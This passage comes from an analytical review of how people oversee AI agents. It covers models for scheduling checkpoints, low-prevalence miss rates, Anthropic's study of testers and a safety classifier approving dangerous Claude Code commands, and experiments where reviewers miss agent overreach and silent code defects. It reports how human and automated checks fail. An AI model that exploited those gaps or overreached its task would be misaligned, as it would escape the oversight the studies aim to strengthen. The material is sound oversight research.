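The sum runs over every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*. She spends the time to confirm whether or not there is an error. If there is no error, she carries on from step *j*. If the first error is at step *m*, she reads steps *i* + 1 to *m*, corrects step *m* and waits while the agent repeats steps *m* to *j*. The last term is *V*(*m* − 1) because the repeated steps can go wrong again, so she has confirmed the work only up to step *m* − 1.

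A task with 16 steps and a compulsory check at the end has 32,768 possible checkpoint schedules. Zhou and colleagues avoid trying them all by using dynamic programming, which solves the end of the problem first and builds on the answer. With one step left, the only option is to check after it. With two left, the user can check after the next step or after both, and the program has already worked out the best schedule for any step that remains. It works back to the start this way, recording the best next check at each point. For 16 steps, it compares only 136 stretches of work.

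A two-step task is small enough to work out by hand. In this example, confirming, diagnosing one step and redoing one step each take one minute. The example leaves out correction time, which is the same for every schedule because every error must be corrected eventually.

Suppose the last step has a 90% chance of success. The user spends a minute confirming it. If it is wrong, she spends a minute diagnosing the error and another waiting for the agent to redo the step, and then has to confirm it again. Her expected time is therefore *V* = 1 + 0.1 × (2 + *V*), which gives 1.33 minutes. If she checks after each of the two steps, she spends twice that, or 2.67 minutes.

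If she checks only at the end, she again spends a minute confirming. One time in ten, the first step is wrong. Diagnosis then takes one minute, redoing both steps takes two, and she checks the whole task again. Nine times in a hundred, only the second step is wrong. Diagnosis then takes two minutes, redoing the step takes one, and checking it again, with any further fixes, takes 1.33 on average. The expected time in minutes is therefore *E* = 1 + 0.1 × (3 + *E*) + 0.09 × (3 + 1.33), which gives *E* ≈ 1.88.

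| Chance of success per step | One check at the end | A check after each step |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.88 minutes | 2.67 minutes |
| 50% | 8.5 minutes | 8.0 minutes |

The two schedules do equally well when the agent succeeds about 62% of the time at each step. The extra check is worthwhile only below that rate.

This is because a two-step task puts very little work at risk. With the same timings, a success rate of 90% and ten steps, checking only at the end takes 12.8 minutes and checking every step takes 13.3. The best schedule checks after steps 3, 6 and 10 and takes 8.7 minutes, about a third less than either. The square-root rule also gives an interval of about three steps, so someone could get close to the best schedule without a computer.

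The best number of checks depends heavily on the agent's reliability. Zhou and colleagues simulated a 16-step image-editing task in which confirming took 10 seconds, diagnosing a step took 3 seconds and redoing a step took 10 seconds. When each step succeeded 70% of the time or less, the best schedule had a check after nearly every step. At 99%, it had a single check at the end, even though 15% of runs would contain an error by then.

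The exact position of the checks seems to matter less than their number, at least when the steps are alike. Zhou and colleagues also simulated schedules that placed checks at random, with 5,000 runs for each. Too few checks and too many both wasted time, and the calculated schedule was only slightly faster than the best random one. Position matters more when the steps differ. In a version where steps 6 to 9 succeeded 75% of the time and the others at least 90%, the checks in the best schedule were closer together around those four steps.

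### A trial with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues then compared their schedules with a single check at the end. They recruited 48 people from a university community, and each supervised an agent in three kinds of task: shopping (8 steps), image editing (12) and Overcooked (16). Everyone did each kind twice with different content, once with the calculated checks and once with only the final check, in varying order. The agent made a mistake at the same point in both versions. Each person also did a seventh run with no mistake, so they would not expect one every time.

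The calculated schedule cut the average task time by 13.54%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds. The saving was 17.4% in shopping, 15.6% in Overcooked and 7.5% in image editing. Intermediate checks cut task time by about 29% when the agent went wrong early and by about 2% when it went wrong in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when it went wrong late.

Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the intermediate checks, 7 preferred a single check at the end, and 2 had no preference. Most (77%) disagreed that the extra checks disrupted their work. But the sessions lasted only about 15 minutes, which is hardly long enough for approval fatigue to set in.

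The trial simulated the agent with prepared screenshots and a spinner labelled "Agent is working", so that every participant had the same waits and saw the same mistakes. This made the comparison well controlled, but four features of the trial limit what a company can conclude from it.

All six runs in the comparison contained an error. At the success rates that Zhou and colleagues fed into their model (87.5% to 93% per step), about a third of real runs would contain none, and the extra checks would only add time to those runs. The 13.54% is therefore the saving for a task that goes wrong, and the average over all tasks would probably be smaller. The timing of the errors could bias the figure in the other direction. At a constant error rate, more first errors come early than late, because a run can only have its first error at a late step if the earlier steps were correct. In the image-editing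 task, about 46% of first errors would fall in the first third of the steps and 22% in the last third. If the trial spread its errors more evenly than that, it had too few early errors, which are the ones where intermediate checks help most.

Waiting for the agent made up 78% of the measured time, confirmation 13% and diagnosis 9%. The participants had nothing else to do while the agent worked, but an employee could answer her mail. She would lose little while the agent worked for ten minutes, and each interruption would set her back by more than the seconds she spent on it. This is a reason to use fewer checks than the model gives.

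The trial compared the calculated schedule only with a single check at the end. A simple rule, such as checking every four steps, might have done just as well, and the simulations with random checks suggest it would have come close.

The schedules also relied on a fixed confirmation time for each kind of task, taken from a pilot study with ten people. In the trial, each confirmation took 38% less time with intermediate checks than with one check at the end, because people had fewer steps to think about. A model that included this time difference would probably schedule more checks. If it also allowed for reviewers who miss errors, it would have to schedule fewer checks or make them more thorough.

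### When the agent doesn't know what the user wants

A delivery date is either right or wrong, but a document can have no obvious mistakes and still not be what the person wanted. Suppose the purchaser asks an agent to write a ten-section guide for new vendors, without saying that she wants it short and friendly. The agent may write one that is accurate but long and formal. Luo and Ding (2026) model this kind of problem in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*.

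In their model the agent produces a piece of work in a fixed number of stages. The user has an ideal in mind for each stage, which the agent knows only from the initial brief and from her feedback. She can review the work a fixed number of times, at stages *n*₁, *n*₂ and so on, and wants to choose those stages to minimise

Σ E[(*x*ₙ − *z*ₙ)²] + Σ *c*(*n*ₖ)

Here *x*ₙ is what the agent finally delivers for stage *n*, and *z*ₙ is what she wanted for that stage. The first sum is the expected misalignment over all stages, and the second is the cost of her reviews.

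Luo and Ding's result depends mostly on two assumptions. The first is that misalignment grows with the number of stages since the last review, at the same pace after every review. This would be true if the user's wishes for each section were her wishes for the previous section plus some random change. The second is that a later review takes more effort, because she has to read a longer document. They also assume that reviewing a stretch of work reduces its misalignment to a fixed fraction of its previous level.

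They prove from these that the gaps between reviews should never get shorter as the work goes on. Suppose the purchaser reviews the guide after sections 5 and 7, leaving gaps of five and two sections. If she swaps the gaps and reviews after sections 2 and 7, the agent still works alone for one stretch of five sections and one of two, so the total misalignment is the same. But her first review now covers two sections instead of five. Swapping the gaps like this improves any schedule that has a longer gap before a shorter one.

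This argument uses only the rising cost of review. Growing misalignment favors equal gaps, because one very long stretch does more harm than two medium ones. Luo and Ding show that if reviews cost nothing, the best gaps differ by at most one stage. As reviews become more expensive, the early gaps shrink and the later ones grow. With ten stages and three reviews, one moderate choice of costs puts the reviews after stages 1, 4 and 9. If the cost rises steeply enough, the reviews come after stages 1, 2 and 3, leaving the last seven stages unreviewed.

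The result assumes that the purchaser rereads the guide from the beginning at each review. If she reads only the new sections, her last review need not take more work than her first, and the reason for widening the gaps between reviews no longer applies. The model also assumes that misalignment grows as fast after the initial brief as after any feedback. If her brief was vague, the first review should come sooner than the model implies.

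### Tests on literature reviews and web pages

Luo and Ding tested six schedules on two kinds of work, with ten stages and three reviews in each. Language models filled every role, including the human reviewer's. In the first test, DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote related-work sections for 40 accepted machine-learning papers from only their titles and abstracts. DeepSeek V4 Pro simulated the human, giving feedback based on each paper's original related-work section. It then scored the results from 1 to 10 for coverage and accuracy. Luo and Ding measured reviewing effort by how much text the simulated human had to read.

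In the second test, the Flash model built ten web pages, one section at a time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave feedback based on a hidden design document, then judged how well the finished pages matched it and how clear their layout was. A schedule's review burden was the sum of its stage numbers, so reviewing at stages 1, 3 and 6 had a burden of 10.

| Reviews after stages | Related work: quality | Related work: tokens read | Web pages: quality | Web pages: cost |
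|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.93 | 0 | 4.36 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 4.86 | 511 | 6.21 | 6 |
| 1, 3, 6 | 4.94 | 819 | 7.74 | 10 |
| 1, 4, 9 | 5.06 | 1,122 | 7.04 | 14 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 5.01 | 1,180 | 7.56 | 15 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 5.05 | 1,797 | 6.58 | 24 |

Any review was much better than none. For the related-work sections, timing made almost no difference to quality. The five schedules with reviews scored within 0.2 points of each other, about the size of the standard errors. Late reviews produced sections just as good as those from the best early schedule, but the reviewer had to read 60% more text. The web pages varied more in quality, and the best came from reviews after stages 1, 3 and 6.

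Luo and Ding correctly conclude that the tests agree with their theory, but the tests could hardly have contradicted it. Of the five schedules with reviews, only the one at stages 7, 8 and 9 has a gap shorter than the one before it, and that schedule is extreme because nobody looks at the work until it is 70% finished. A fairer comparison would have used a schedule such as 4, 7 and 9, where the gaps shrink gradually. Among the schedules that follow the rule, the scores don't clearly favour widening gaps either. On web pages, the nearly even 2, 5, 8 scored higher than 1, 4, 9.

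The cost figures for the web pages are also based on the assumption that later reviews cost more. The same model gave the feedback and judged the result, so the scores may partly reflect how closely the agent followed that model's preferences. The tests are stronger evidence that a few reviews improve long pieces of work than that reviews should be spaced further apart as the task goes on.

### Even gaps or widening ones

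The two models suit different jobs. Zhou and colleagues' model tracks the chance of an error at each step, so it suits a job like rescheduling a delivery, where anyone can tell whether a step is right. It also calculates how many checks to make. Luo and Ding's model tracks the agent's uncertainty about what the user wants, so it suits writing a guide or designing a page, where that uncertainty is the main difficulty. With this model, the user has to decide how many reviews she can manage.

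The two models' spacing is more similar than it first appears. If every step is equally risky and every check takes the same effort, the first model gives nearly even gaps, like the 3, 3 and 4 of the ten-step example. So does the second when reviews take no effort. In one simulation by Zhou and colleagues, confirmation took 5 seconds at first and half a second longer with each step, and the best gaps became wider towards the end. In both models, then, checks should be closer together at the start if reviews take more effort as the task goes on.

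A weaker reason to give the first few steps the most attention is that early errors spoil the most work. In the trial, intermediate checks saved the most time when the error came early, but that saving was relative to checking only at the end. If the purchaser checks every three steps, a mistake can spoil at most three steps before she has a chance to find it, whether it happens at step 1 or step 7.

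Checking more often early in a task needs some further justification. One is that the agent may make more mistakes at the start. Some processors also fail most often early in a run, and Bautista-Gomez and colleagues note that the gaps between saves should then grow over time. A second justification is a vague brief, which can be corrected after a first look at the work. A purchaser who is new to an agent may also want to see a few early steps to find out how reliable it is. If the hard steps come late, the agent may make more mistakes there, so more of the checks should go there.

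### When the riskiest step comes last

Suppose the purchaser's agent finishes the job by paying the vendor, and she can't get the money back if it pays the wrong account. Neither model fits this case well as it stands.

In the model by Zhou and colleagues, she could give the payment step a low success rate, which would move checks closer to it. But the model counts only time and assumes that the agent can redo any step, so a wrong payment would add only the seconds needed to repeat it. The compulsory last check also comes after the final step, when the money has gone. Zhou and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest that later versions count money and risk as well as time, and consider a mandatory check on high-stakes actions however accurate the agent is.

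Luo and Ding's result could make matters worse, because it moves checks away from the end. Their model gives misalignment the same weight at every stage, and their theorem doesn't cover the work after the last review, which can be most of the job when reviewing is burdensome. In practice, they recommend putting the last review at the final stage. A review there works for a guide, which the purchaser can still revise before anyone else sees it, but it is too late if the final stage is the payment.

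She can avoid this by always requiring her approval before the payment and using either model only to schedule the earlier checks. She can estimate the value of that approval with the break-even rule for single outputs. If nine steps lead up to the payment and each goes wrong 2% of the time, there is a 17% chance that the agent is about to pay the wrong amount or the wrong account. If a wrong payment creates ten hours of extra work and a five-minute check catches 80% of wrong payments, the check saves about 80 minutes on average.

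Earlier checks reduce this figure, but she still needs the last one. Even if she has confirmed everything up to step 6, there is a 6% chance of a new error in the three steps since, and the five-minute check still saves about 28 minutes. She should compare the payment itself with the original order rather than rely on the agent's log. In the preliminary study by Zhou and colleagues, the most common error was a mismatch between what the agent reported and what the screenshot showed, such as 4 July in the report and 9 July in the screenshot.

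## Experiments on whether reviewers catch errors

The models so far take the hit rate, *h*, as given, and the schedules for long tasks assume that reviewers notice any wrong step they look at. The oldest evidence on whether they do comes from psychology studies of how people search pictures, and it suggests that *h* may fall as an AI system improves.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs that roughly imitated an X-rayed suitcase. When the share of pictures containing a tool fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate quadrupled, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

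The low-prevalence effect has since turned up in many other searches. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, report that rarity alone can raise the miss rate from 10% to 30–40% or more. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches from a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Part of that gap may be due to unfamiliarity, since a player who has hardly ever seen an item may not recognise it. But experience does not fully prevent the effect, which also occurs in trained radiologists and airport security officers, as *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with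 probe trials* notes.

People could miss rare targets because they see them less well or because they become more reluctant to report them. Signal detection theory separates the two. Sensitivity, *d*′, measures how well a reviewer can tell wrong outputs from correct ones, and the criterion, *c*, measures how much evidence she wants before she rejects one:

*d*′ = *z*(*h*) − *z*(*a*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*h*) + *z*(*a*)]

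Here *a* is the false rejection rate, and *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. The purchaser who rejects 80% of wrong drafts and 2% of correct ones has a *d*′ of 2.9 and a *c* of 0.6. If she raises her criterion to 1.1 and her sensitivity stays the same, she rejects 63% of wrong drafts and 0.5% of correct ones.

Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons of a low share of targets (1–30%) with a medium one (40–60%), taken from 29 publications. They measured the differences with Hedges' *g*, which is expressed in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. People used a much stricter criterion when targets were rare (*g* = 1.80), but their sensitivity barely changed (*g* = 0.13, with a confidence interval that includes zero). The shifts were bigger when the two shares were further apart.

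### What this could mean for a better AI

Suppose a new model cuts the share of wrong drafts from 5% to 1%. If the purchaser's hit rate stayed at 80%, escaped errors would fall from 10 per thousand drafts to 2. If she also became stricter about what counts as an error, as in the example above, nearly 4 would escape. The better model would still help, but each check would be less useful than if only the error rate had fallen. At two minutes a draft, she would spend 315 minutes for every error she caught, compared with 250 if her hit rate had stayed the same and 50 with the old model.

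She isn't necessarily careless. If she thinks an unnecessary rewrite is as bad as a missed error, it makes sense to reject fewer drafts when almost all of them are right. But her firm may consider a missed error a hundred times worse. Rewards can correct some of this mismatch. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets more quickly and accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal, although rarity had a stronger effect than reward when the two conflicted.

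There are several reasons to expect a smaller effect in AI review than in the laboratory. Caruso and colleagues found much larger shifts in experiments where researchers told people after every picture whether they were right (a difference of 0.97 in *g*). When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. By contrast, the purchaser may not hear about a wrong email for weeks. Smaller studies also reported larger shifts, which may indicate publication bias. Caruso and colleagues could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons.

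The shift can also go the other way. Caruso and colleagues describe classification tasks without feedback in which people widened a category as its members became rarer. If rude drafts almost disappeared, the purchaser might start rejecting ones that were merely brisk. Her false rejection rate would then rise, and the better AI would seem no better to her than the old one.

Some misses may be slips in responding. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that people had got used to answering "nothing there" too quickly, and that they caught many of their own mistakes when they could correct their last response. This supports giving AI reviewers an undo button or a short delay before an approved email goes out. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's group later tried seven changes, including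 slower responses and searching in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms.

All of these experiments used pictures. A baggage screener and the purchaser can both look at an item for as long as they choose, but a knife is visible in the X-ray, while someone has to open the order to see that a delivery date is wrong. The low-prevalence effect is therefore a good reason to measure *h* again after a model improves, but a poor basis for predicting what *h* will be.

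### One dangerous command in a coding session

Anthropic's August 2026 study of its coding agent, Claude Code, is closer to ordinary AI review. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it was harmless because only the displayed text had changed.

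The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. An automatic classifier, a model that judges whether an action is safe to run, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' blocking rate fell from about 17% to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic also compared the testers and the classifier command by command. The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. If either could have blocked a command, together they would have stopped 943, only 6 more than the classifier alone. A second reviewer adds little if they notice the same errors as the first, and the testers mostly caught commands that the classifier also caught. They blocked about 5% of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, well below their average of 13.6%.

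### How auto mode replaces the prompts

The classifier is the core of auto mode, which Anthropic made the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August. Auto mode first applies the user's own permission rules, except those broad enough to let the agent run any code. The classifier then checks each remaining action. It is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, and the rest run without a prompt.

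After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the job or asks the user for permission. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval. The classifier should never approve some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address. To run one of those, the user has to leave auto mode or type the command herself.

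Under this arrangement, a person sees few prompts, and only after the classifier objects. If the visual-search results carry over, she will probably be more suspicious of these prompts than of a fiftieth routine request. But she may not have paid attention to the session for an hour and may have little idea what the agent was doing. Anthropic doesn't give a hit rate for people in this position, although that rate matters most for its new default.

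### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic had an interest in the result, so independent replication would be valuable. Still, a gap of 75 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, and with this many testers the margin of error on the 13.6% is only about 2 points.

A more serious concern is that the testers were not working on their own projects. A developer whose own database is at risk has more reason to read a command before approving it. She also knows which files matter, so she may recognise a dangerous command that a stranger would miss. Both differences would raise her hit rate above the testers', though no one knows by how much.

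Anthropic offers some evidence from real use. It had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and they may keep manual approval for their riskiest work. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, so it doesn't give the rate of harm in ordinary ones.

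The fall from 17% to 5% needs the most caution, because each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say how many testers were in each group or whether the vendor randomised the command's position. If the vendor inserted it after a set time, for example, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts would include more people who clicked through without reading, and who might have approved the command just as readily at the start.

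Even with random positions, the cause would be uncertain. By the fiftieth prompt, a tester may be tired, but she has also learned from a long run of harmless commands that danger is rare. Fewer prompts would reduce fatigue, but danger would be just as rare unless the remaining prompts were riskier on average.

Anthropic also doesn't report how often testers blocked harmless commands, or how often the classifier did in this test. Without those rates, readers can't tell how much of each score reflects skill at distinguishing harmful commands from harmless ones and how much reflects a tendency to block, because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

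The software developer Simon Willison agreed on his blog the next day that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but pointed out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He also asked for "more independent confirmation", chiefly of Anthropic's separate claim that auto mode resists malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. That is sensible, but a careless review of those changes would be no better than the reviews in Anthropic's study.

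### Does asking less often make people more careful?

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment that varied which of an agent's 18 actions needed approval. Seven of the actions were overreach, meaning they went beyond the agent's task. One group of 34 people had to decide whether to approve every action. Another group of 44 had to decide only on the actions the system was unsure about, which included all seven overreaching ones.

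People approved 40% of the overreach when every action needed their approval and 46% when fewer actions did. If fewer prompts made people more careful, the second figure should have been lower. The difference is small enough to be chance, and this part of the analysis was exploratory. Eighteen prompts are also too few to tire most people. But the result doesn't support the idea that people use the attention they save on harmless prompts to examine the others more closely.

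A third group wrote their own rules in advance for what the agent could do. In the initial sample of 94 people, the share of overreach this group blocked was 25 percentage points lower than in the group that approved every action. So a firm that replaces approval prompts with user-written rules could end up with less protection, even though the prompts worked poorly.

### A clearer display

Reviewers may miss errors because the software makes them hard to see. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that browses the web and shows its actions in a long log with screenshots.

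In the first study, people gave the agent tasks and checked its work. One task was to calculate what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In the most common error, which occurred six times, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. Only three of the users noticed.

The second study tested three summaries of the log. People recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between summaries, so this is only a rough comparison. Participants said they often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart can show that the agent visited the right website without showing that it read the wrong price there.

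For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the requirements and assumptions into a new display, with links to the relevant parts of the log. Twelve new people each judged eight finished answers, four with the new display and four with the old one. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Old display | New display | Effect size (*g*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 |
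| Time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 |
| Time when the person found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 |
| Confidence when the person missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 |

The difference in accuracy is two more correct judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that people found 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so *h* was 54% both times. The gain came entirely from the correct answers, because people rejected two of them with the old display and none with the new one.

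People's higher confidence when they missed an error is more worrying. The new display put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent's log recorded as met, even if the log was wrong. A reviewer who sees a row of green ticks may reasonably feel that someone has already checked. All of the estimates are imprecise because there were so few participants. The confidence interval for the increase in confidence when people missed an error runs from 0.01 to 1.88, and the intervals for the other effects include zero.

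These people also missed almost half of the errors under conditions that should have helped them. Half of the answers were wrong, judging them was the whole task, and each person had about five minutes per answer and free use of the web. Neither the rarity of errors nor a long run of prompts can therefore explain the misses.

### Checks that could not find the error

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how reviews go wrong by having 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it failed the automatic tests, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, meaning it passed the tests but broke one of the written requirements. The instructions warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

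People fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. They did some checking beyond the compulsory tests in 65 of the 71 cases, but only 35 cases included a check that could have exposed the defect. The person fixed the defect in 26 of those 35. In another 5, they saw the evidence but didn't realise what it meant, and in the other 4 they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. The remaining two fixes came about in other ways.

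In one task, code meant to total a customer's charges ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal the error, and neither would testing a cancelled charge. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should be zero. Asking people to check this code twice as often would help only if one of the extra checks involved a refund.

After the first three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their solutions had done. Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They did additional checks in about 92% of cases in both rounds, but in the second, more of the checks were relevant and participants interpreted the results better. Practice could explain some of the gain, and so could suspicion, since one participant said that failing a task had made him think there might be a trap.

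Reviewers' suspicion after a visible failure may not last. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. If this result holds up, an AI that is right most of the time would keep making its reviewers less suspicious again. But the second group had only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

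Skill also mattered. Python beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The task mattered even more than skill. Success ranged from 8% on the hardest defect to 75% on the easiest, so any single success rate for "people reviewing code" depends heavily on which errors the experimenter picked.

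Reviewers rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they failed to fix the defect. This overconfidence casts doubt on surveys such as the one in *Let the Agent Do It?*, where 70.1% of practitioners reported paying close attention to permission requests. Those practitioners may well be paying attention, but that is weak evidence that they would notice a bad request.

### Separating frequency from everything else

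The hit rates in these studies vary widely, as do the conditions.

| Study | How common hidden errors were | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One prompt per session | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 2 tasks in 6 | 28%, then 51% after feedback |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | 4 answers in 8 | 54% with either display |
| *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* | 7 actions in 18 | 60% when approving everything, 54% when approving less |

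Anthropic's testers caught the smallest share of errors, and errors were rarest in their test, as the low-prevalence effect predicts. But they also had to judge a command in the middle of other work, while the people in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study spent almost four minutes on each answer. The table can't show which difference was responsible.

Only the permission-policy experiment changed how often people had to approve something while keeping the errors the same, and it found no benefit from asking less. Anthropic's figures for early and late prompts are the main evidence that frequency matters. If the number of prompts caused the whole fall in the catch rate *h* from 17% to 5%, cutting prompts could bring it back to 17%. Late in a session, people asked about a random 30% of commands would then catch about as many dangerous ones as people asked about all of them, since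 0.3 × 17% is about 5%. They would catch more if the 30% were the riskiest commands.

That is a good case for fewer prompts, but fewer prompts alone can achieve little. Testers missed 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, before fatigue had much time to build up, so most of the misses must have other causes. Perhaps the prompt showed a command without its effects, or the testers had nothing at stake or lacked time and knowledge.

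Expertise and stakes probably help, but the evidence doesn't suggest that they remove the effect of rarity. Better programmers found more silent defects, but Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices in how much their criterion shifted. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants said he would have checked more if the tasks had mattered, but none of the four agent studies varied what people stood to lose.

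A firm that cuts the number of checks could use the time saved to make the remaining ones longer. In the coding study, people spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed a silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Some of the extra time went to the repair itself, so the difference doesn't prove that longer checks find more errors. Researchers could easily test this by giving reviewers the same outputs and the same total time, and having some check every output briefly while others check half of them for twice as long.

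## Workplace records of review delays and approvals

Researchers set a reviewer's workload and time limit in an experiment, but at work new requests arrive whether or not she has finished the last one. Company records show how long work waited for her, how much she approved and how much went ahead without her, though they rarely show which errors she missed.

### A company that doubled its output

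He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer merged per month. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review, and merging it adds the changes to the main program.

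The average developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. AI may not explain the whole increase, since developers chose when to start using it and how heavily. The main estimate by He and colleagues is that AI use multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5. But reviewers had to handle all the extra work, whatever caused it. The company's total volume of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled.

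The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a reviewer's comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The table's figures are approximate because they come from applying these shares to the growth in volume.

| For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 | Early 2025 | April 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and commented | 39 | 65 | 1.7 times |
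| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 | 2.9 times |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 | 9 times |
| Total | 100 | 310 | 3.1 times |

People at the company commented on more pull requests than before, but the amount of new code grew much faster. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. AI reviewers took over much of the remaining review, and the share of pull requests they looked at rose from about 19% to about 84%.

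An approval without comments can be careful, because a small, correct change may need none. But the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so reviewers should have had more to comment on.

He and colleagues also compared AI-written pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the company set its goal, the AI-written ones took about 15% longer to get a first human review and 20% longer to go from that review to a decision, even though they didn't go through more rounds of revision.

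Across the company, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests took at least 66 hours at the worst point in 2025. The overall delay then fell because more code was merged without a comment from a person. Among pull requests that did get such a comment, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours before the surge, 114 at the peak and still about 73 in 2026.

### Did less review let more errors through?

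The company's quality figures barely moved. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%. He and colleagues call this essentially flat, but the unmerged share grew by two thirds. The share that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. Developers opened a bug fix within a week of an AI-written pull request more often than after other pull requests, but they also opened more new features, so they seem to have been busier in general.

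Even if reviewers had been catching a fair number of errors, the effect of losing those reviews would be hard to see. If a human reviewer catches 30% of the errors in the code she reviews, then by the formula for escaped errors, cutting the review share from 89% to 68% lets through only about 9% more errors per pull request. Revert counts cover only the errors that someone noticed and chose to undo, so a change of that size could easily fail to show up in them. The AI reviewers may also have caught some of what people no longer looked at. He and colleagues treat the figures as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they don't rule out damage that takes longer to appear, such as code that is hard to maintain.

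This was also a single company, with unlimited AI budgets and a public target. Open-source projects show a similar drift, but less clearly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the review rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for those with signs of it. The gap disappears after weighting by contributor, which suggests it comes from a few prolific people whose work gets little review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most open-source pull requests by people working with AI closed without explicit review.

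### Why waiting grows so fast near full capacity

When a reviewer's workload doubles, people may wait far more than twice as long. Suppose she works eight hours a day and a review takes 30 minutes on average, so she can do 16 a day. Requests arrive at random, and some take much longer to review than others.

| Requests per day | Share of her time in use | Average wait before she starts |
|---|---|---|
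| 8 | 50% | 30 minutes |
| 12 | 75% | 1.5 hours |
| 14 | 88% | 3.5 hours |
| 15 | 94% | 7.5 hours |
| 16 or more | 100% | grows without limit |

The waits are in working hours, so at 15 requests a day the average request waits almost a full working day. Requests wait because the reviewer can't save up idle time. If none arrive on Monday morning and six arrive together that afternoon, she needs spare time later to clear them. At 8 requests a day she has time for eight more, so she clears the backlog within a day, but at 15 she has time for only one more, and it takes most of a week.

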